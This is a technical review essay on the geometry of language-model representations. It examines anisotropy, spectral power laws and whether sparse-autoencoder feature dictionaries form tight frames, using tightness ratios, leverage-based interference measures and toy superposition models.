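"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" estimated the directions of 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B from word pairs. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related concepts overlapped more. But 27 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, with typical cosines of about ±0.016.

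Park et al. extended the approach to categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They found, for instance, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that the vectors for related categories form the corners of a polytope.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), reran this analysis on nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and got similar right angles and polytopes. They also got them with real categories when they replaced the model's output matrix with a random, untrained one. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

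Their explanation is easiest to see when there are no more tokens than dimensions, in which case whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular and equally long. Let a, b and c be three of these vectors, and invent a category that contains the three tokens. If its direction is a + b + c, then

(a + b + c)·(a − b) = 0

whatever the tokens mean. Real vocabularies are larger than d, so the right angles are only approximate, with errors of the order of 1/√d.

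The critique shows that near-right angles after whitening are poor evidence of learned structure, but it does not undermine every result of Park and colleagues. When they added their "male to female" vector to a hidden state, the model's prediction changed from "king" to "queen" without becoming more likely to be capitalised, which would not be expected of random directions. However, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) again treats values near zero under the causal inner product as a sign that concepts are separable, and such values need to be compared with those for random directions.

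### What remains in real models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that hidden states are locally isotropic. They identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds, which are curved surfaces within the larger space. If this is right, the hidden states are still not spread evenly over all d dimensions, because vectors near a low-dimensional surface leave most directions almost uncovered.

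Cai and colleagues also relied on cosine similarity, which reveals little about the shape of a centred cluster, as Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) point out in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*.

Rajaee and Pilehvar grouped hidden states into clusters, centred each cluster separately, and applied the score that compares sums of exponentials along different directions (1 means isotropic):

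| Centring | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| One average for all | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 clusters | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 20 clusters | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.26 | 0.60 |

They call BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic after clustering, although a score of 0.26 is low for that description. GPT-2's hidden states remained stretched along a line. Its tiny scores may exaggerate how far it differs from the other two models, because the exponentials make the score sensitive to the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Centring 20 clusters can also remove up to 20 spikes, by interlacing, so it can do more to make the vectors isotropic than subtracting one average.

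More recent work examines the whole spectrum. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) notes that researchers have found power laws in the covariance matrices of vision models and large language models. In a power law, the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−α), so the eigenvalues decay slowly, with no sudden drop. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits power laws to activations inside feed-forward layers, not to the hidden states of the residual stream, and illustrates the range with exponents of 0.8 and 1.5. In 768 dimensions, after removing the top eight components, the largest remaining eigenvalue would be about 12 times the average of the remaining eigenvalues for α = 0.8, and about 46 times for α = 1.5.

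For token embeddings, *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law from the skewed frequencies of tokens. It treats the eigenvalues beyond the first few as a flat noise floor. But the height of this floor is the average of those eigenvalues, so the calculation does not show that they are equal.

A power-law spectrum in the hidden states would rule out a tight frame made of the hidden states themselves, but not one made of a dictionary's feature directions. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that data with a power-law spectrum keep the same exponent, up to a logarithmic correction, after a random projection and a simple nonlinear function. Slow spectral decay in hidden states can therefore come from unequal feature strengths, even if the feature directions are random and form a nearly tight frame. *Spectral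 theory of large data with power-law latent features* (2026) proposes a model of this kind as a null hypothesis to rule out before looking for further structure.

These measurements all use activations or token vectors, so none of them tests a dictionary of feature directions. That would require an estimate of the dictionary, such as one learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Whether the removed directions matter

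One objection to setting directions aside is that the model uses them. Disabling rogue dimensions can badly damage a model, and dominant directions can represent properties of the text. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the top components of clusters of punctuation marks and function words reflect sentence structure, while those of verbs reflect tense. Yet removing the top components of each cluster raised GPT-2's score on a sentence similarity benchmark from 25 to 62. The information in these components may still help the model predict the next word, even though it interferes with comparing meanings.

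Anisotropy may be useful. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, adding a loss term that could raise or lower isotropy. Raising isotropy tended to reduce performance, while lowering it outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, by up to 1.2 points.

These gains are small, and the method had two extra settings to tune, which gave it more chances to score higher. Its isotropy score also pools the hidden states of all layers, so differences between layers count as anisotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning may not show whether isotropy is harmful in general, because fine-tuning forces a model to change quickly. Still, their results fit those of *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022), which found no consistent benefit from methods that make transformers more isotropic.

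Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, offer the explanation that strict isotropy is incompatible with the clusters a classifier needs to separate its classes. This is too strong as a general rule, since four equally large, tight clusters around (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an isotropic covariance matrix. But the centres of c clusters span at most c − 1 dimensions after centring, so with two classes and 768 dimensions, tight clusters do make the hidden states anisotropic.

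This means that a defender of the tight-frame account cannot dismiss the removed directions as noise and still claim that the frame covers everything the model represents. The remaining feature directions may still be evenly spread.

The defender can reply that a constant offset may be useful without representing anything about the text. Write a hidden state as h = μ + r, where μ is the average and r is the rest. A later layer that computes Ah + b then gets

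Ar + (Aμ + b)

The offset works like an addition to the bias b, the constant that a layer adds to its result, so deleting the offset can harm the model even though it is the same for every text. The comparison is only approximate in a transformer, because the offset also affects the length by which the normalisation layers divide.

Mu and Viswanath provide some evidence that networks learn to compensate for an offset shared by all word vectors. They trained recurrent text classifiers that first subtract a learned vector from every word vector, using either the original or the centred word vectors as input. If the networks compensate for the offset, the vector learned from the original input should equal the one learned from the centred input plus μ, the mean word vector. The cosine between the observed and predicted vectors averaged 0.66, compared with about ±0.06 for random vectors in 300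 dimensions. A similar experiment on removing the top components was inconclusive.

The bias argument does not automatically extend to principal components, because their strengths vary between tokens. One can test whether this variation matters by fixing each strength at its average, as Sun, Chen and colleagues did with massive activations. If the model's loss rises sharply, the direction represents something about the text, and the defender has to count the features along it as exceptions to the tight frame.

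## Testing feature dictionaries directly

A tight-frame theory makes a claim about feature directions, and the best available estimates of those directions are the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Computing the frame operator F of a released dictionary requires only its vectors, not the language model. None of the dictionaries measured this way is a tight frame, but how far they are from tight depends greatly on the measure used.

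### The largest eigenvalue in GPT-2

Franco and colleagues examined SAE dictionaries for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, which Joseph Bloom had released in 2024. Each dictionary has 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions. Franco and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 and computed

E = (d/n)F − I

which is zero for a tight frame. The norm of E, meaning its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer.

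The paper's main text and a figure caption both give these numbers as the norm of E. One sentence in the appendix gives them as the norm of F, but this must be a slip. The eigenvalues of F add up to 24,576, so the largest is at least 24,576/768 = 32 and cannot be 10.

An eigenvalue λ of F corresponds to the eigenvalue λ/32 − 1 of E. Since λ is never negative, no eigenvalue of E can be below −1, so a norm of 10 or more must come from the largest eigenvalue of F. The tightness ratio is therefore the norm plus 1, or about 11 to 56. Random directions would give about 1.4, so the directions in these dictionaries are spread much less evenly than random ones.

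Dividing the tightness ratio by d gives the vectors' average squared cosine with the most crowded direction, which measures how far they lean towards it. This average is between 1.4% and 7.3% here and would be 0.13% in a tight frame.

The mean cosine between dictionary vectors cannot exceed the same quotient, so it is at most 0.07 in every layer. Ethayarajh found a mean cosine of about 0.6 between hidden states in most of GPT-2's layers. The dictionaries are therefore far from tight, but their vectors do not form anything like the narrow cone of the hidden states.

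The weaker claim, that the dictionary splits into tight frames on perpendicular subspaces, also fits these numbers poorly. In the least even layer, one of the frames would need about 1,800 unit vectors per dimension, while the dictionary averages 32 per dimension.

### One crowded direction or many

The largest eigenvalue alone does not determine whether the excess lies along one direction or many. The 768 eigenvalues of F add up to 768 when each is divided by their average. If the largest is then 56, the other 767 could all be about 0.93, in which case removing one direction would leave an almost perfectly even dictionary. But 13 eigenvalues could also equal 56, leaving an average of about 0.05 for the rest. In a layer where the largest is 11, as many as 69 directions could share that value.

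Franco and colleagues do not report the rest of the spectrum. In a toy experiment, they imitated GPT-2's anisotropy by stretching a tight frame along a single random direction, but this was a modelling choice and is not evidence of where GPT-2's excess lies.

In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the excess is spread over many directions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average vector from SAE dictionaries for this model and fitted a power law to the 100 largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. At layer 12, the j-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to j^(−0.47), so the first is about nine times the hundredth. At layers 0 and 24, the exponents were −0.24 and −0.25, so the first is about three times the hundredth. For 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the first would be only about 1.1 times the hundredth.

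The removal defence fails when eigenvalues decay this slowly. Allowing one exception per hundred dimensions would permit removing 23 directions. On the fitted line for layer 12, the eigenvalues still fall by half between the 24th and the 100th, compared with about 7% for random directions.

Li and colleagues left out the smallest eigenvalues, attributing their sharp drop to limited data. That is reasonable if one treats the dictionary as a sample from a larger population of features. But if the theory is about the dictionary itself, a poorly covered direction counts against tightness just as a crowded one does.

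They also found that the eigenvalues of the hidden states decay more slowly than those of the dictionary. This is surprising because a few directions dominate the hidden states in many other models. A line fitted through 100 eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale can miss one or two very large ones, so the comparison does not establish that Gemma's hidden states are more isotropic than the dictionary.

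### Pairs of nearly identical vectors

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, looked at the most similar pair of vectors in a dictionary. From the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting many points into few dimensions without much distortion, they derive that n directions can keep all their absolute cosines below

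√(20 ln n / d)

For a dictionary with the shape of GPT-2's, this limit is 0.51. They report that pretrained SAE dictionaries often exceed it, even though it is well above the largest cosine among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, which would be about 0.21.

A single such pair rules out an equiangular tight frame, in which every cosine would be about ±0.036, but not tight frames in general, which can even contain exact duplicates. Lee and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries are unreliable because SAEs fail to find directions as close to perpendicular as the space permits. But the lemma only proves that such an arrangement exists. The language model's features may not be arranged that way, in which case an accurate SAE should not find that arrangement.

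### Interference under the best readout

Borobia and colleagues reached results that look much more favourable to an even dictionary, using a measure based on interference. For each feature i, they allow the best possible reading vector g. It must satisfy g·wᵢ = 1, so that it reads the feature at its correct strength, and it should pick up as little as possible of the others:

minimise the sum of (g·wⱼ)² over all j ≠ i

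Including feature i, whose own term is 1, turns the sum into gᵀFg. At the minimum, Fg has to be a multiple of wᵢ, which gives

g = F⁻¹wᵢ/ℓᵢ, with remaining interference 1/ℓᵢ − 1

where ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ is the leverage from the proof about saturated dictionaries. A feature with low leverage is hard to isolate because the others can imitate it cheaply. If one writes wᵢ as a combination of the other vectors, the smallest possible sum of squared coefficients is ℓᵢ/(1 − ℓᵢ). In the three-colour example, each leverage is 2/3 and the formula gives 2. This is correct, since red is minus green minus blue.

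Averaging the interference over all features and dividing by the Welch floor gives

R = (d/(n(n − d))) × (1/ℓ₁ + … + 1/ℓₙ − n)

The leverages always add up to d, so R is 1 when they all equal d/n and larger otherwise. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1) have leverages 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so R = (2/3) × (1 + 2 + 2 − 3) = 4/3. Borobia and colleagues also write the excess as an exact measure of how unequal the leverages are:

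1/ℓ₁ + … + 1/ℓₙ − n²/d = the sum of (ℓᵢ − d/n)² / ((d/n)²ℓᵢ)

Because of the ℓᵢ in the denominator, features with low leverage count most.

The paper reports R for 40 released matrices, computed after scaling all columns to length 1. Of these, 24 are SAE dictionaries for Qwen, Pythia and SmolLM2 models, and 16 are weight matrices from the feed-forward layers of LFM2.5-350M, a small language model, though the paper often calls all 40 dictionaries. R ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018, with both extremes from Qwen dictionaries. For every matrix, R was higher than for random directions of the same shape.

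| Vectors | Sets | R |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 7 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAEs for a randomly initialised SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| SAEs for the trained SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 |
| SAEs for Pythia-160M | 3 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 |
| SAEs for three Qwen models | 11 | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

The two SmolLM2 rows are the most informative because they compare a trained model with a randomly initialised copy. EleutherAI trained SAEs on both, using the same recipe, data and ten layers. The trained model had the higher value in all ten layers, so most of the excess reflects what the model learned. A little of it seems to come from SAE training itself, since the randomly initialised copy still scored above random directions. The comparison covers only one small model.

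R depended more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. For Qwen3-8B, R was 1.08 at layer 4, 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. In Pythia-160M, R hardly changed between dictionaries with 5 and 85 vectors per dimension. The leverages were more unequal in the larger Pythia dictionaries, but mostly because of features with high leverage, which have little influence on R.

Borobia and colleagues also use the leverages to calculate how many features can be active at once before linear detection must fail. Above this limit, there is at least one feature that no linear rule with a threshold can detect correctly in every combination of active features. The limit was lower for all 40 matrices than for random directions, by 4 to 40 active features. It describes a worst case, and because it is calculated from the same leverages as R, it adds little independent evidence.

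### How a dictionary can be uneven and near the floor

A single dictionary could have both a tightness ratio of 56 and interference within 20% of the floor, though the two seem hard to reconcile. These figures come from studies of different dictionaries.

If one applies an invertible matrix A to the whole space, each wᵢ becomes Awᵢ and F becomes AFAᵀ. The new leverage is

(Awᵢ)ᵀ(AFAᵀ)⁻¹(Awᵢ) = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ

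which is the old one. Stretching the space along one direction can raise the tightness ratio as far as one likes without changing R, as long as nobody rescales the vectors afterwards.

The best readout adapts to the 45-degree cone and almost completely ignores the shared direction. This is why the cone, with its tightness ratio of 384, is exactly at the floor.

A dictionary like GPT-2's could score nearly as well. Suppose half of the 24,576 vectors have no component along some direction u, the other half have 14.6% of their squared length on it, and the remaining parts of each half form a balanced tight frame. The tightness ratio is then 56, but the leverages differ by only about 17%, and R is 1.006, lower than for almost all of the SAE dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues measured.

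A high R gives equally little information about the tightness ratio. Each 1/ℓᵢ is at most the largest eigenvalue of F, so their average is too. For the Qwen3-8B dictionary with R = 1.2018, this average is 19.0 and the average eigenvalue is 16, so the tightness ratio must be at least 1.19. But a dictionary of random directions with the same shape has a ratio of about 1.56. The result does prove that the Qwen3-8B dictionary is not exactly tight, since a unit-norm tight frame has equal leverages.

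A poor dictionary can also have R = 1. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a dictionary made of several copies of the same set of perpendicular axes. With 32 copies of each axis in 768 dimensions, the dictionary is an exact tight frame and R is 1, but no readout can identify which of the 32 copies is active.

If GPT-2's later layers used a tied readout, a tightness ratio of 11 would raise total interference to at least 1.13 times the minimum, and a ratio of 56 to at least 5 times the minimum. To avoid this, the model has to learn reading vectors that compensate for the crowded directions.

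Franco and colleagues' toy experiment suggests that an attention head can learn to do so. They froze a stretched dictionary and trained only the head, to respond to certain pairs of features. Even with anisotropy close to GPT-2's maximum, the singular vectors of the head's weights had an average cosine above 0.75 with the features. Multiplying these vectors by F improved the match considerably, as expected if the head had learned to read feature i with F⁻¹wᵢ, the direction of the best readout. Neither paper tests this in a language model.

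### What SAE training can add or hide

An SAE's sparsity penalty can push its vectors into a cone even if the model's own features don't form one. Suppose that all hidden states share an offset of length 10, that about 50 features of strength 1 are active on each token, and that the SAE has no constant term. The SAE could represent the offset with a separate always-on vector of strength 10, which would add 10 to the penalized sum of strengths. The penalty favors tilting all the vectors instead, until each has a cosine of 0.2 with the offset. The 50 active features then supply the 10 units together, and their strengths grow by only about 2%, which adds about 1 to the sum.

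Training would therefore favour the tilted dictionary. Its tightness ratio would be about 31, well within the range that Franco and colleagues measured.

In most current SAEs, the decoder bias accounts for the mean activation, so the dictionary's features don't have to represent it. A shared component that varies from token to token, such as a rogue dimension, can still pull feature directions toward it.

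The SAE's bias can also hide a real cone. If the model's features share a component and their total strength is about the same on every token, the shared part of the hidden states is nearly constant. The SAE can then absorb that part into its bias and learn feature vectors without it. An SAE can therefore make the features look either more or less evenly spread than they are.

Some training recipes leave out the first token because its massive activations would dominate the reconstruction error. This choice probably matters less for the dictionary than for the hidden states. A single unit vector adds at most 1 to any eigenvalue of F, even if its feature is always on and strongly active, and the average eigenvalue in GPT-2's dictionaries is 32. Explaining a tightness ratio of 11 this way would require hundreds of vectors in the same direction.

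Dead features, which never activate, are a more serious problem. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dead vector still contributes to F and changes the leverage of every other feature, although removing it would not affect the reconstruction. About 1,800 nearly identical dead vectors, 7% of the dictionary, would be enough to give GPT-2's least even layer its ratio of 56. According to Lee and colleagues, Bloom trained these SAEs with ghost gradients, an extra training signal for inactive features, which should have reduced the number of dead ones.

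Dead vectors that still point in roughly random directions can also make a dictionary look more even than it is. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% of the vectors were dead. If the dead vectors in such a dictionary were randomly oriented, a tightness ratio of 10 among the other vectors would appear as about 4. Recomputing F with only the vectors that activate on ordinary text would remove both errors.

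An SAE's vectors also may not correspond to the features the model uses. Li and colleagues doubt that individual SAE features are the most natural units, and they cite work by Bussmann and colleagues suggesting that these features are combinations of more basic ones. Such combinations could easily make F uneven. If hundreds of vectors for different kinds of program code all contain the same "this is code" component, F has a large eigenvalue along it, whereas a dictionary of basic features would include that component only once.

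The comparison between trained and randomly initialised models is the best available check, because the same SAE recipe produced both sets of dictionaries. So far this comparison exists only for R. Computing the tightness ratio of the same SmolLM2 dictionaries would be easy and much more relevant to the tight-frame claim than R.

### Networks with known feature directions

In toy networks, researchers can read the feature directions from the weights, so none of these problems with SAEs arise. Borobia and colleagues first used gradient descent on unit vectors in 16 to 64 dimensions to directly minimise the interference of a tied readout. All 36 runs ended very close to a tight frame. Training can therefore find tight frames when low interference is the only objective.

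They then trained networks with 50 to 400 hidden dimensions on a task that isn't defined in terms of interference. Each network had to apply the ReLU function to twice as many sparse inputs as it had hidden dimensions. R was between 18.6 and 32.3 when the loss was the squared error, but at most 1.0006 when it was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily.

In networks with 50 dimensions and 100 features, the average leverage is 0.5. With the fourth-power loss, all leverages were between 0.48 and 0.52. With the squared error, they ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, so some features had almost a whole dimension each and others had practically none.

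These values of R use the features' actual lengths, so even a value of 30 does not rule out a tight frame. In a tight frame, each feature's leverage is proportional to its squared length, so R can be very large when the lengths differ. The experiments show that the choice of loss can determine whether features share the space evenly, but language models train on neither of these two losses.

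## Asking whether unequal and correlated features explain the departure

The proof that a tight frame minimises interference assumes that all features have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Features of real text differ greatly in frequency, and some tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. The SAE dictionaries measured to date are far from tight. This therefore refutes the simplest case of the packing theory, in which features are equal and independent, but it may not refute the broader theory that models arrange features to limit errors in reading them.

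### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two features are each active on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength 1, and both are active on a fraction q. The hidden state is a single number. The network reads each feature with its own direction and sets negative readings to zero. Shi and colleagues calculate the loss for two arrangements when the features are independent, so that q = p². The calculation extends to any q, where a third arrangement is also worth considering.

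- **Opposite directions** (1 and −1). The network reads a feature correctly if it is active alone. If both are active they cancel, and the network misses both. The expected squared error is 2q.
- **One feature dropped** (1 and 0). The network misses the second feature whenever it is active, so the error is p.
- **Same direction** (both 1/√2). Each reading is half the sum of the two strengths. This is correct when both features are active. When only one is, both readings are 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/2. This happens on a fraction 2(p − q) of tokens, so the expected error is p − q.

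For p = 0.1, the errors are:

| Both features active | q | Opposite directions | One dropped | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Usually | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Giving two features the same direction works better than giving them opposite directions once q exceeds p/3, meaning that each feature is present more than a third of the time the other is. Independent features also meet this condition when p is above 1/3, since p² then exceeds p/3. Shi and colleagues mention an exact calculation by Tom McGrath that found a similar regime for common, independent features.

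All three arrangements are tight frames in one dimension, so this example shows how co-occurrence changes the best arrangement but not whether co-occurrence makes a dictionary less tight.

### Frequent features get more room

With unit vectors, a tied linear readout and independent features, the overlap between features i and j adds

(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

to the expected error. Overlap between two high-variance features is thus more expensive than overlap between two low-variance ones. If training also weights errors on feature i by its importance Iᵢ, the first factor becomes Iᵢσⱼ² + Iⱼσᵢ². In both cases, a network can reduce its error by keeping the frequent or important features apart and letting the others crowd together.

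In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features had vectors longer than 1, and the overlaps among these vectors were near the Welch floor. Rarer features had vectors shorter than 1 and overlapped more. The well-separated group contained about d²/2 features, or all of them if there were fewer than that.

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) started with equal features and then made their frequencies unequal. When the features were equally frequent, a network with 10,000 features and too few dimensions dropped some of them entirely. With enough dimensions (about 350 when 50 features were active on average), it represented all of them with vectors of nearly equal length.

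To study the directions alone, Guo and colleagues trained a version in which all vectors had to have the same length. The mean and variance of the cosines both reached their theoretical minimum, so the vectors nearly formed a tight frame and nearly added up to zero. In 1,000 dimensions, the minimum variance for 10,000 vectors is 10% below the value for random directions, so this result reflects training. The simplest version of the theory therefore works well for equal, independent features.

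Guo and colleagues next made the most frequent feature about five times as frequent as the average. Frequent features then had higher leverage, meaning a larger share of the dimensions, and less interference. Because their leverages are unequal, the feature directions cannot form a unit-norm tight frame. The packing theory itself predicts a departure from tightness when feature frequencies differ.

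The weaker claim, that the dictionary splits into tight frames on perpendicular subspaces, may still hold. Each feature's total squared cosine with the others was close to 1/ℓᵢ − 1, the value for a saturated dictionary of unit vectors, where Dᵢ = ℓᵢ. But with ten features per dimension, random directions would also come within about 10% of this value.

In an appendix on non-uniform sparsity, Ivanov and colleagues report that the linear relation between Dᵢ and squared length still holds. The appendix adds little evidence, because it contains only a few plots and one sentence, and that sentence refers to *uniform* sparsity, presumably by mistake. Their proof that tight frames are stable during training covers only uniform sparsity.

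The length of a feature's vector is not a reliable sign of how frequent the feature is, because toy models have given opposite results. Frequent features had longer vectors in the networks of Liu and colleagues and shorter ones in those of Guo and colleagues. In Guo and colleagues' networks, a feature with less interference needs a less negative bias to filter out that interference, and so needs less length to make up for the bias. Liu and colleagues used a modified weight decay that pushes lengths towards 1, which may account for the difference.

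Unequal frequency alone probably cannot explain the tightness ratios of 11 to 56 in GPT-2's dictionaries. Suppose the most frequent features each have their own dimension and the rest share the remaining space evenly. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, giving 100 of them their own dimension raises the ratio only to about 1.15. To reach 11, about 700 features would need their own dimension, and the other 23,876 would have to share 68. The spectrum would then clearly split into 700 eigenvalues of 1 and 68 of about 351.

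Language may be a more extreme case than these toy models, however. Guo and colleagues found that represented and dropped features form distinct groups only if feature frequency falls more slowly than about 1/rank. Liu and colleagues measured token frequencies that fall at about that rate.

### When overlap helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies correlated features using real text. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each sample is a list of zeros and ones recording which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. A toy network compresses the list into d numbers and reconstructs it with a tied readout, a bias and a ReLU. Because the features are known in advance, their directions can be read from the weights and their correlations measured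 in the text.

The network's reading of feature i is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ over all j ≠ i + bᵢ)

The packing argument treats the sum over the other features as noise. But if wᵢ has length less than 1, the first term falls short of fᵢ, and correlated features can make up the difference through that sum. In the one-dimensional example, two features that share a direction each supply half of the other's reading. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

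The case without the ReLU has an exact solution. The best WᵀW is then the projection onto the top d principal components of the feature strengths. If the strengths vary along no more than d directions, reconstruction is perfect, and (measuring strengths from their averages) the other features contribute exactly

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

which is the part that feature i's own vector leaves out.

In this solution, F has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a projection, and these are all 1. So F = I, and the dictionary is a tight frame when its vectors keep their actual lengths, however strongly they cluster. Suppose that, in two dimensions, three features always occur together and a fourth is independent of them. The best linear network assigns (1/√3, 0) to each of the first three and (0, 1) to the fourth. The coverage is 1 in every direction, but the mean cosine is 0.5. Scaling the vectors to length 1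 raises the coverage of the first axis to 3, and the tightness ratio becomes 1.5. A unit-length dictionary can therefore look uneven because correlated features share a direction, even if the network uses all directions equally.

Constructive interference also requires smaller weights overall. The squared lengths of the feature vectors add up to d in the linear solution, but to roughly n if every feature has a vector of length 1 and the ReLU filters out the interference. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the second sum is about ten times the first. Weight decay penalises squared length, so it favours the linear solution.

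Correlated data do not always lead to this solution, and the same correlations can produce different geometries depending on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 synthetic features with cyclic correlations, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU and linear networks both arranged the features following the cycle. With six to ten, the ReLU network instead arranged them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

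On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words by meaning, with separate clusters for verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The clusters were seen in UMAP plots, which draw high-dimensional vectors on a page and distort angles and distances. The plots show that related words are neighbours but do not measure how far the dictionary is from being a tight frame.

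The months give clearer evidence. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and the first two principal components of the month data form a circle. The month vectors learned by a 1,000-dimensional network form the same circle. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they appear with, so "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a text mentions all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, and the network does not reconstruct the word by mistake. A linear readout recovered 98% of the variance of the month features, even though no two of them were perpendicular.

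The network relies even more on context for rarer words. It reconstructed "Beatles" poorly when no other word was present, but did better in context in 81% of the samples that contain it. Even if the network is predicting the word from its neighbours and hardly storing it, this would still affect the dictionary, because the word's direction has to point towards those neighbours.

The correlations also have to differ between pairs of features to favour an uneven arrangement. Guo and colleagues tested a case in which features tend to be active together, but to the same degree for every pair. The network needed more dimensions to represent all the features, and an approximation that assumes evenly spread vectors still predicted this trend.

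If particular correlations determine the geometry, networks trained on the same data should learn similar arrangements from different random starts. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this with ten networks per condition, comparing the cosines between the same pairs of class vectors. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' lists of cosines was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 when classes were correlated in pairs and 0.80 when the correlations linked all classes. So the positions of individual features look predictable from their correlations only when those correlations are rich enough.

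### Two readings of the same geometry

These results support the view that tight frames are the limiting case of a correct theory. In this theory, a network places features so that it can read them with little error, given how often they occur and co-occur. Equal and independent features give a tight frame, unequal features give an uneven frame, and correlated features can give clusters and circles. If so, an SAE dictionary that is not tight would show only that the features of language are unequal and correlated, which is already accepted.

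Some interpretability researchers hold instead that features are arranged in ways that no packing account explains. For example, language models place the days of the week in order on a circle. Suppose someone knew every feature of a layer and when each is active, and built a replica with the same features in random, nearly perpendicular directions. If packing fully explained the arrangement, the replica would lack nothing important. However, it would lose the order of the days, which later layers might need to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Friday.

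A defender of packing can answer that the circle follows from correlations. The usual objection is that a complete table of correlations already contains nearly all the structure in question, so the correlations would then need explaining. This objection is fair if the correlations come from the model's own features, but less convincing against Prieto and colleagues, who counted the correlations in text without using the network.

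Their paper also has the best evidence for the opposing view. They trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not produce any geometry. Yet the network arranged the cities as on a map, and a linear readout fitted on some cities located the others with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when they kept the map coordinates and fixed more than 90% of the dimensions at their averages, but it fell to 22% when they removed the coordinates instead. A network that adds numbers on a clock face forms circles in the same way, because the task requires them.

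Prieto and colleagues do not count this as superposition. In their view, the network has two features, one for each coordinate, and the cities are just points with different values of them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature, which greatly affects F. If an SAE gave 1,000 cities a unit vector each, all in the same plane, they would add 1,000 to the total coverage of two perpendicular directions in that plane, so at least one eigenvalue of F would be 500 or more. In a dictionary with the shape of GPT-2's, this alone gives a tightness ratio of at least 15.6, whereas two coordinate vectors would hardly change F.

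The tightness ratio cannot settle the dispute about positions, because F does not depend on which feature has which vector. If twelve evenly spaced vectors on a circle represent the months, they form a tight frame of the plane whether or not the months are in calendar order. Positions could therefore be meaningful in a perfectly tight dictionary or meaningless in an uneven one.

### Predicting the dictionary in advance

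The packing theory could earn support by predicting a dictionary from statistics collected beforehand:

1. Count how often a set of properties occur and co-occur in text, without using an SAE. The activity of SAE features would make the test circular, because an SAE computes it from the vectors that the theory is supposed to predict.
2. Train a packing network on these counts alone, and record the eigenvalues of F and the cosines between individual pairs.
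3. Repeat this after shuffling each property's occurrences separately across the texts. This preserves the frequencies and destroys the correlations.
4. Compare both predictions, and random directions, with the vectors that a language model's SAE has for the same properties.

Words would be a practical choice of features, since Prieto and colleagues note that SAEs often find features for words like those in the vocabulary they use. If the shuffled data predict the spectrum as well as the original data do, unequal frequency is enough to explain it. If only the original data predict it well, correlations matter. The individual cosines are a stricter test than the spectrum because they depend on which feature has which direction.

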